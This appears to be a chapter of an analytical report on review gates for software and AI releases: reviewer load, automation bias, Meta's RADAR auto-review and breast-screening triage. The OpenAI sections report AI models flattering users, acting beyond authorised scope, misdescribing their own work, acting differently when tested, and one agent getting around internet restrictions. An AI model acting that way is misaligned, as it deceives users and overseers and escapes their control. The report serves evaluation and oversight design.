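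## What human reviewers do with escalated cases

An escalation is useful only if somebody has time to review it. If a check judges 1,000 changes a day and escalates 15% of them, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day. An engineer who can spare two hours a day can decide six cases, so the team would need at least 25 such engineers.

### How load turns into delay

Escalations arrive irregularly, so reviewers who are busy nearly all the time build up long queues. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary widely around an average of s. If reviews fill a share ρ of the reviewer's available time, the average time from escalation to decision is s/(1 − ρ). With 20-minute reviews, that gives:

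| Reviewer's load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes |
| 80% | 100 minutes |
| 90% | 200 minutes |
| 95% | 400 minutes |

These minutes count only the time set aside for reviewing. For someone who reviews for two hours a day, 400 minutes takes more than three days. To keep the load at 80%, the team has to set aside 62.5 hours a day for the 50 hours of work. Setting aside 52.6 hours instead saves about ten hours a day but makes the average escalation take four times as long.

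Sharing a queue shortens the wait. Suppose seven reviewers working eight-hour days handle the day's 50 hours of work, a load of 89%. If each has a separate queue, a decision takes 187 minutes on average. If they share one queue, it takes 39 minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague's cases pile up. A team should therefore send an escalation to a named group when several people could decide it equally well, and record who takes it. Only cases that need a particular specialist should go to one person.

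Delay also changes which cases are worth escalating. In the earlier examples, a review of ordinary code cost $50 and holding the change cost $40 an hour. At 80% load, the wait adds $67 to the cost of each review, and the escalation band shrinks from 0.53–6.6% to 1.0–5.5%. At 95% load, the wait adds $267, which brings the total to $317. A review by the fallible reviewer can't be worth more than that, so the band practically disappears. An overloaded team would do about as well with a gate that only passed or failed changes.

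### When nobody answers

Without a rule for unanswered escalations, a change stays blocked until its author gives up or finds someone to override the gate. Each escalation therefore needs a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody answers by then. Halfway to the deadline, the escalation can go to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, the gate must either block or release the change, as it would if there were no reviewers. For ordinary code, blocking is the better choice only when the risk is above 2.4%.

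If the system releases a change when the review deadline passes, reviewers may learn that a request goes away if they ignore it, and an author could submit a doubtful change just before a holiday to avoid a review. Blocking the change and alerting the team is the safer default, though a team might make an exception for low-risk changes that it can easily reverse.

If many escalations expire, a longer deadline helps only when the backlog is temporary. If cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can decide them, the queue will grow whatever the deadline, and the team will need more reviewers or fewer escalations.

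### A company whose code outgrew its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where review work grew much faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

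The estimate of the tools' effect on output comes from comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Colleagues whose AI use didn't change in those months served as the baseline. The review figures are simpler company-wide trends, so they can't show how much of the change the AI tools caused.

Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

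| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, and an AI reviewer that has already reported the small problems leaves people less to write about. But pull requests that were reviewed with comments also took longer. Before the surge, one in ten of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes went through without a commented review.

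He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share of pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

These figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out a slower decline, because a team may repair a defect without reverting the change that caused it, and some defects take months to surface. They also don't show whether the 32% of pull requests that no person reviewed were the safest ones. The paper advises companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and a gate with an escalation band makes that decision explicit. The paper also advises them to monitor the code that people no longer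 read.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how 400 repeat reviewers of code written by AI agents changed with experience, using 11,429 of their reviews. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviewers whose comments fell most tended to have the largest rise in approvals. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same repositories over the same period, and the AI agents' changes had not become smaller.

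The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers may instead have correctly learned to trust the agents, which an approval rate can't rule out. To tell the two apart, a team has to know which approved changes were defective.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's judgement instead of checking the evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports two errors of this kind in a simulated flight task. People with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid had not reported, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than people without the aid.

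Wrong AI suggestions also mislead experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

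Software developers also let an AI review guide their attention. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small Java or Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of them. They asked each developer for three reviews: one with no help, one that started from a GPT-4 review, and one with a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-generated. Some developers did fewer than three.

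The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported. Those given either kind of AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on more varied parts of the code. The GPT-4 reviews helped developers find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

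GPT-4 was superseded long ago, and a current model would probably report more of the serious problems. Developers may still narrow their attention, since they also did so with the review that listed everything. This would matter most when the AI review is good but incomplete, because they would then have little reason to look elsewhere.

In a developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

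### When defects are rare

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Those who had rarely found a tool gave up sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

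Defects can be similarly rare among escalated changes. In the earlier example, the gate escalated 280 of 1,000 changes, and about six of those 280 would be defective. An engineer who decides six cases a day would see a defect about once every eight working days. The miss rates from that experiment don't carry over, because reading code is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture. But a reviewer who has approved 40 sound changes in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

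### Does a graded warning help?

An on/off alarm doesn't let people tell strong warnings from weak ones. A likelihood alarm adds one or more levels in between, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault".

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this idea in *Likelihood alarm displays*. Participants tracked a moving target while deciding whether four numbers indicated a signal. An automated monitor reported how likely a signal was, by colour or in synthetic speech. These graded warnings could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

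*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and binary alarms while people also worked on a second task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Letting people check the underlying data improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm. This checking hurt their performance on the second task only when the alarms were binary.

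Reviewers are in a similar position, since they have their own work between escalations. The experiments suggest grading warnings by strength and giving reviewers direct access to the evidence. But the laboratory decisions took seconds, so the findings may not apply to longer reviews. Grades also help only if higher-graded changes are more often defective. Reviewers may skip reading a change because its grade is low, so the team should check how many defects they miss at each grade.

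### Breast screening as a three-way system

Breast screening has produced some of the best measurements of systems in which AI decides the clear cases and people decide the rest. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested such a system on past mammograms from the German screening programme. An AI model scores each examination from 0 to 1. Examinations below a lower threshold count as normal, and those above an upper threshold count as suspicious. A radiologist decides the ones in between without seeing the AI's result.

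The table shows the results at two screening sites whose images the researchers had not used to develop the model. The test set had 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 without. Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of examinations without cancer that were judged normal.

| Who decides | Correctly cleared by AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
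| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, with more cleared and fewer flagged | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, with fewer cleared and more flagged | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI alone was less accurate than a radiologist, but in the main setting the combination was better than either. The model outperformed the radiologists on the cases where it was confident, and they decided the rest. The last two rows show the effect of moving the thresholds. Clearing more examinations automatically saves work, but in the fourth row the system catches slightly fewer cancers than a radiologist working alone.

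This study was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict. The test set also contained only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it could not show whether the AI would catch cancers that both original readers had missed. Vara, which developed the system, funded the study.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a later study of the system in use that covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist used the AI software, it marked the examinations it classified as clearly normal. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed no warning until the radiologist had finished reading. If the radiologist had judged the examination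 normal, an alert then showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back about the same share of women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without.

The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 (48%), and 204 of those women had cancer. The study had not followed the women long enough to show how many of the rejected alerts were right. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had marked normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unmarked. They still found 20 cancers among the ones marked normal.

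The comparison has weaknesses. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had marked as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, which matters because the unadjusted recall rate was higher with the AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). Much of the rise in detection also came from an early form of cancer that might never have harmed some of the women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with an interval that included zero.

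Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation by Verboom and colleagues on past Dutch examinations. An AI model decided an examination when its prediction was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists read 61.9% of the examinations, and detection and recall hardly changed. They also made more mistakes on the examinations with uncertain AI predictions. In a trial of Google's system in British screening (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*), live images differed enough from the earlier test data that the thresholds had to be reset.

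The accuracy figures do not carry over to code. A mammogram reader looks for one disease in a standard set of four images, but a code change can have many kinds of defect, some of which depend on files it doesn't touch. Screening programmes can also confirm a suspicion with a biopsy and a clean result with a follow-up examination two years later, whereas a release team may never learn that a change was defective. The screening models were built for this one task, with thresholds calibrated on large sets of past cases, and few AI code checks have comparable records.

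### Designing the review request

A gate could work like the PRAIM alert, so that the AI check does not steer the whole review. The reviewer first reads the change and records a provisional decision. The gate then shows any serious finding the reviewer did not mention, with its location and evidence, and the reviewer confirms or changes the decision. The reviewer still benefits from the AI's findings, but sees them only after looking at the rest of the code. The log also shows how often the AI changed a decision, and the team can later check which changes were right.

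Reviewers who see the AI's opinion last may take longer to find their way around a large change, and they may dislike this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them catch more defects. None of these studies tested showing an AI opinion last in a code review, so a team that adopts this order should compare it with its current one.

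The first screen still has to explain why the reviewer is being asked. It could contain:

- the change, its purpose and the test results
- the decision the reviewer has to make, such as whether the team could reverse this database migration
- the strength of the warning, if past cases show that the grades are meaningful
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody decides

It should leave out details that are irrelevant to the risk but could sway the reviewer. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, some with planted bugs. The researchers randomly described each author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not. Only the seniority label biased the ratings. Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant remarks about an author can sway AI judges too.

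In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but did not examine it more closely. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may therefore slow them down without making them more thorough.

Difficult cases may justify a second reviewer. In German screening, two radiologists read each examination separately, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague. Suppose two code reviewers each miss 30% of defects and wrongly stop 5% of sound changes, and either can stop a release. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 9% of defects and wrongly stop almost 10% of sound changes. Using the earlier costs and ignoring the cost of waiting, adding the second reviewer lowers the expected cost of a change with a 5% risk from $374 to $236, but raises that of a change with a 1% risk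 from $135 to $166. The second reviewer would help less if both had the same blind spots.

A team can measure how often its reviewers miss defects by adding test cases with planted defects to the queue. If reviewers handle 150 real escalations a day, adding 7 or 8 test cases would take them about two and a half hours. At the defect rate from the earlier example, this would raise the share of cases containing a defect from about 2% to 7%. The higher share might keep reviewers more alert, but it could also make them block more changes that are sound. The team can measure how often they do this by including past changes that have run for a long time without trouble.

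After seven working days, the team would have about 50 results. If reviewers missed 15 of the 50 planted defects, the measured miss rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 44%. That estimate is still imprecise, since the fail threshold for ordinary code would be 9.9% if the true miss rate were 19% and 4.6% if it were 44%. With 200 results at the same measured miss rate, the interval would narrow to 24–37%.

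The test cases have to resemble real escalations, because a miss rate measured on obvious defects would be too low. The gate must also block them from release, even if a reviewer approves one. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, and should see the planted defect as soon as they decide. If managers use the results to rank individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, and the tests would no longer measure how they treat ordinary cases.

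## Automated checks in real releases at Meta and OpenAI

A company can also reduce the load on reviewers by letting an AI check release low-risk changes without them. Meta does this with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes in detail. OpenAI has published less about its gates, but two of its launch decisions show what can happen when a new version of an AI system does well on some tests and has worrying results on others. It released one such version in April 2025 and withdrew it within days, and it shelved another in September 2026.

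### Risk scores in code freezes

RADAR relies on a risk score that Meta first developed for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when a company stops most changes to avoid outages. At first, Meta's release team decided which changes could go ahead. Later, experts listed the most important files, and Meta held any change that touched them. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, used past changes to compare these lists with a statistical model that scored each change. The lists would have held 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that led to outages. The model would have caught 60.8% while holding the same number. Its most important inputs were earlier outages, the number of reviewers and the number of files in the change.

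Meta used this model in the winter 2023 freeze. The model held 16% of changes, and engineers merged about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta merged 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages, which is about two thirds fewer outages per merged change. But this comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of anything else that changed at Meta between the two winters.

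In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained language models on past changes because a statistical model did not take the code itself as input. The statistical model could flag a change that only added comments because the same file had caused trouble before. They compared the two approaches, and the table shows the results for the best language model, calculated from the ratios they report.

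| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by the statistical model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26% |
| 10% (medium impact on users) | 27.9% | 42% |
| 50% (high impact on users) | 84.6% | 89% |

A gate that held changes at random would catch 5%, 10% and 50%. The language model's advantage was largest when the gate held few changes. An engineer whose change was held could make it less risky, wait until the freeze ended, or ask a manager to approve it for one of several standard reasons.

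Meta calls this measure the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is its word for a code change). Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports 19 uses for the company's risk tools. During one major partner event in 2024, the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have stopped. Meta says the impact on production was minimal but does not give the number of incidents.

A mistaken low score can do more harm in RADAR than in a code freeze, because RADAR uses the score to help decide which changes can skip ordinary review. During a freeze, changes still go through that review, and the score adds another barrier.

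### How RADAR handles a change

Meta built RADAR because its engineers were producing code faster than colleagues could review it. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR processes a change in the following steps.

1. It identifies whether a person or an automated source wrote the change. The automated sources are scripts that apply a fixed transformation, scripts that use a language model, and RACER, an AI agent that carries out routine coding tasks from prepared instructions called runbooks.
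2. It checks whether the author or source is eligible and whether the change touches excluded code. Open-source code is excluded, as is code subject to US financial-reporting rules.
3. It compares the Diff Risk Score with the threshold for that source.
4. A language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. To accept the change, it must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, place every part in a safe category and find no sign of risk.
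5. If everything passes, RADAR merges an automated change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. For a change written by a person, RADAR tells the author that it can go ahead.

Fixed-rule scripts skip steps 3 and 4 because Meta has already approved the scripts. Adams and colleagues list "deterministic validation" among the stages but do not describe it as a separate step. It may refer to the builds and automated tests, which must be in an allowed state before a person's change can qualify.

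Safe categories include formatting, documentation, new tests and the removal of unused code. Risky ones include security weaknesses, logic errors and large structural changes. However, Adams and colleagues say that RADAR's AI can also approve changes to what a program does if it judges them correct and low-risk.

Each RACER runbook needs its own record of success. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and only a few can have been reverted or rejected by reviewers. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, so a new runbook cannot qualify just because it has not had time to fail. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

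Changes written by people have to meet other conditions. The author needs a suitable role and must belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so that an engineer is available to deal with problems. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. A change that passes RADAR's checks can merge immediately, with a human review afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that also meets those doesn't need human review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

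The confidence requirement is hard to evaluate because Adams and colleagues do not report how often the AI is right when it rates its confidence at 8. Jung and colleagues found that an older model's stated confidence barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. If the same were true of Meta's model, most of the protection in step 4 would come from the categories.

### A check that can pass or escalate but not fail

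If a change does not qualify at any stage, RADAR sends it to ordinary human review. Adams and colleagues sometimes write that the AI "rejects" a change, but they only mean that a person has to look at it. RADAR can therefore pass or escalate a change but cannot fail one, whereas Cloudflare's reviewer can block a merge.

RADAR can let a defective change merge without review if its thresholds are too loose, but it cannot cause a false block by itself. If the thresholds are too strict, RADAR escalates some changes needlessly, and their authors wait for a review that every change used to need. Meta can therefore start with strict thresholds without stopping anyone's work, and relax them later.

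The drawback is that reviewers receive even changes that there is good evidence are defective. If reviewers miss 30% of defects, as in the earlier cost examples, failing these changes would cost less than escalating them. But those examples assumed that a reviewer could only approve or stop a change. Reviewers at Meta can also ask the author to correct it, which makes escalation more useful.

Because RADAR requires an explicit acceptance, a crashed or unavailable AI should leave the change with human reviewers, which is a reasonable default. Adams and colleagues do not discuss outages. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day and merges about 62% of those it reviews, so an outage on such a day could leave reviewers with about 15,000 changes they would not normally see.

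### Thresholds and volume

RADAR's risk thresholds are percentiles. At a threshold of 20%, a change qualifies only if its score is among the safest 20% of changes.

| Source of the change | Share safe enough to qualify | AI reads each change |
|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | No risk threshold | No |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | 50% | Yes |
| Other AI sources | 20% | Yes |
| Person | 5% | Yes |

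People face the strictest threshold. One reason may be that a runbook repeats one narrow task, which gives Meta a record to judge it by, while a person's next change may be unlike the last one.

Each part of the company can set its own thresholds, so these figures do not apply everywhere. Adams and colleagues give two different accounts of one organisation, OrgA. In one passage, it uses the 50% and 20% thresholds for automated changes. In another, its threshold is so relaxed that the risk score has practically no effect, and the AI review is the main check.

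A percentile does not show how risky a change is. The safest half of all changes might have a 0.01% or a 1% chance of causing an incident. If AI agents made all of Meta's code riskier, the safest half would still qualify despite the added risk. A team that uses percentiles should therefore keep measuring the incident rate at the threshold.

Meta also raised a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues do not say which sources this affected. They report that 60.31% of eligible changes were approved after the move but give no earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. Separately, 26.31% of changes passed the verification step.

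In total, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, so a company can run such a gate at a large scale. The share of Meta's code that skips human review cannot be calculated from the published data, which do not include the total number of changes in the same period.

### What the incident rates can show

The main safety claim is that RADAR-reviewed changes have one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Both differences are statistically significant, but this does not show that AI review caused them, because RADAR selects changes that were already less likely to cause trouble.

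In the earlier study by Abreu and colleagues, the riskiest half of changes, as ranked by their best language model, contained 89% of those that caused incidents. The safest half contained the other 11%, so selection alone, without AI review, produced an incident rate about one eighth as high. RADAR selects much more narrowly. It excludes sensitive code and sources with a record of incidents, and then its AI looks for routine changes such as formatting and the removal of unused code. Selection could plausibly account for the whole difference.

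Adams and colleagues do not adjust the safety comparison for risk. A fairer comparison would match RADAR's changes with human-reviewed changes that had the same risk score, size and purpose. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted over time. They also note that teams can repair a defect without declaring an incident, that some reverts are only precautions, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident.

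The reported rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those may never have merged, in which case they could not have caused an incident. If every incident came from changes that RADAR merged itself, the incident rate for those changes would be about 1.6 times the reported one, or roughly one thirty-first of the rate for other changes instead of one fiftieth. On the same assumption, the revert rate would be just over half the rate for other changes instead of one third. The reported rates could also overstate the risk of the changes RADAR merged, because they include incidents from changes that RADAR escalated and people approved.

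Adams and colleagues also conclude that raising the threshold did not make releases less safe. The published rates cannot support this because they combine changes from before and after the threshold was raised. If 400,000 changes before the increase caused four incidents and 135,000 changes after it also caused four, the incident rate would have nearly tripled, but the combined rate of eight in 535,000 would still look low.

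The most direct evidence about human review is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident linked to RADAR and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that is right, skipping human review did not cause those incidents. But the experts knew how each case had ended, and the number of incidents is not published. Their judgement also doesn't cover defects that led to a revert or a quiet repair.

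Meta could test the claim by having people first review a random sample of the changes that RADAR is ready to merge. Incidents may be too rare for this test. If one such change in 50,000 causes an incident, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 1.2 million changes in each group, at the usual 5% significance level. Reverts are probably more common. If teams revert 1% of these changes after human review, about 43,000 in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 1.2%.

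Another method, which would need no extra reviews, is to compare changes just below a risk threshold with those just above it. A change at the 49th percentile is about as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can skip human review. If the AI misses more defects than people do, incidents or reverts should be more frequent just below the threshold than just above it. The comparison would give no evidence about changes far from the threshold.

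### The "over 330%" reduction in time

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduces the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The paper does not include the times themselves, so readers cannot check which meaning is right.

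The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. If nothing else changed, this would shorten the whole process by at most 35%. Medians do not add up exactly, but total time fell by much more, which suggests that RADAR's changes also differed in other ways. For example, they may have needed fewer corrections.

Adams and colleagues describe their method as similar to difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. They do not publish the full model, and they call the results observational estimates. People tend to review easy changes quickly too, so part of the estimated time saved may come from selecting easier changes.

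Faster merging can also reduce how much engineers learn about each other's code through reviewing it. None of these measures covers that loss. Adams and colleagues say a network analysis found this trade-off favourable so far, but they do not report its results. They expect that the balance may shift as RADAR handles more changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what happened.

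The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. In a preliminary assessment a week after the launch, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four main sources of evidence.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the update |
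|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Skills such as maths and coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and some high-stakes questions | Not reported separately |
| Test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

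None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, but its research on related problems was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts alone, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

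The user test worked like a canary release, but thumbs-up ratings were among the results it measured, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could therefore do well in the test because of that flattery. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but no less biased, just as running a biased AI judge more times doesn't correct its bias.

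Asking a person to decide did not prevent the mistake. OpenAI's staff already knew that the testers and the measurements disagreed, but they had no test that could settle the disagreement. OpenAI could have kept the old version running while it wrote conversations designed to provoke flattery and compared the two versions on them. The company mentions no deadline that would have made such a delay a problem.

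By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. A team that relies on a rollback to limit the damage from a false pass should allow for the time the rollback takes and the days it may take to notice the fault.

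OpenAI then said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and could block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality. Previously, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) more to track progress than to stop launches. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user tests look good. Other changes included adding tests for sycophancy and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers.

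The case does not show how often testers' doubts are right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but does not say whether testers had felt uneasy about the others. If testers voice doubts before most launches, blocking the launch each time would stop many sound updates. A company can find out how often the doubts are right by recording testers' opinions before each launch and comparing them with later complaints and rollbacks.

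### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was due in October as part of ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, as reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

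GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which does not identify the evaluations. In some tests, the model continued working without asking for permission, tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately.

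Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. This may be related to its getting worse at staying within scope, since a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to go past a limit that gets in its way. An average over all the tests could have hidden that decline behind the gain in persistence.

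OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. It is not known whether this was one of the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The 0% is also weaker evidence if OpenAI ran only a few cases.

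The two OpenAI cases differ mainly in what the company had measured. In 2025, testers had a vague sense that something was wrong, but the measurements looked good. In 2026, the company treated specific bad results from evaluations of the model's behaviour as a reason not to launch. That decision fits the policy it had announced after the GPT-4o rollback, but other pressures may have mattered as much. OpenAI had just paused some work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said that agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

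OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which assess whether a model acts as people intend, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

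This resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently does not require a new version to match the old one on every such test. GPT-6.2 may have come closer than GPT-6.1 did, but nobody outside the company can tell because the results for GPT-6.1 are unpublished.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better under test than after release, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

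### Who made the decisions

At Meta, a change's author decides whether to merge it once RADAR allows this. Nobody decides on an automated change individually unless someone rejects it during the delay. People decide earlier, when they approve a script, admit a runbook or set a threshold. Adams and colleagues do not name the organisations or say who has the authority to do each of these. They say Meta can pause automation for a use that causes incidents.

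OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch uses "we" throughout and does not state who decided to launch, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them had the power to stop the release. The company promised explicit approval of a model's behaviour before future launches but did not say who would give it.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers raised the problems during testing. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press accounts don't say whether Jain made it. They also don't say whether a failed evaluation automatically blocked the launch or people decided after weighing the results. Jain's comment that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off suggests that people decided.
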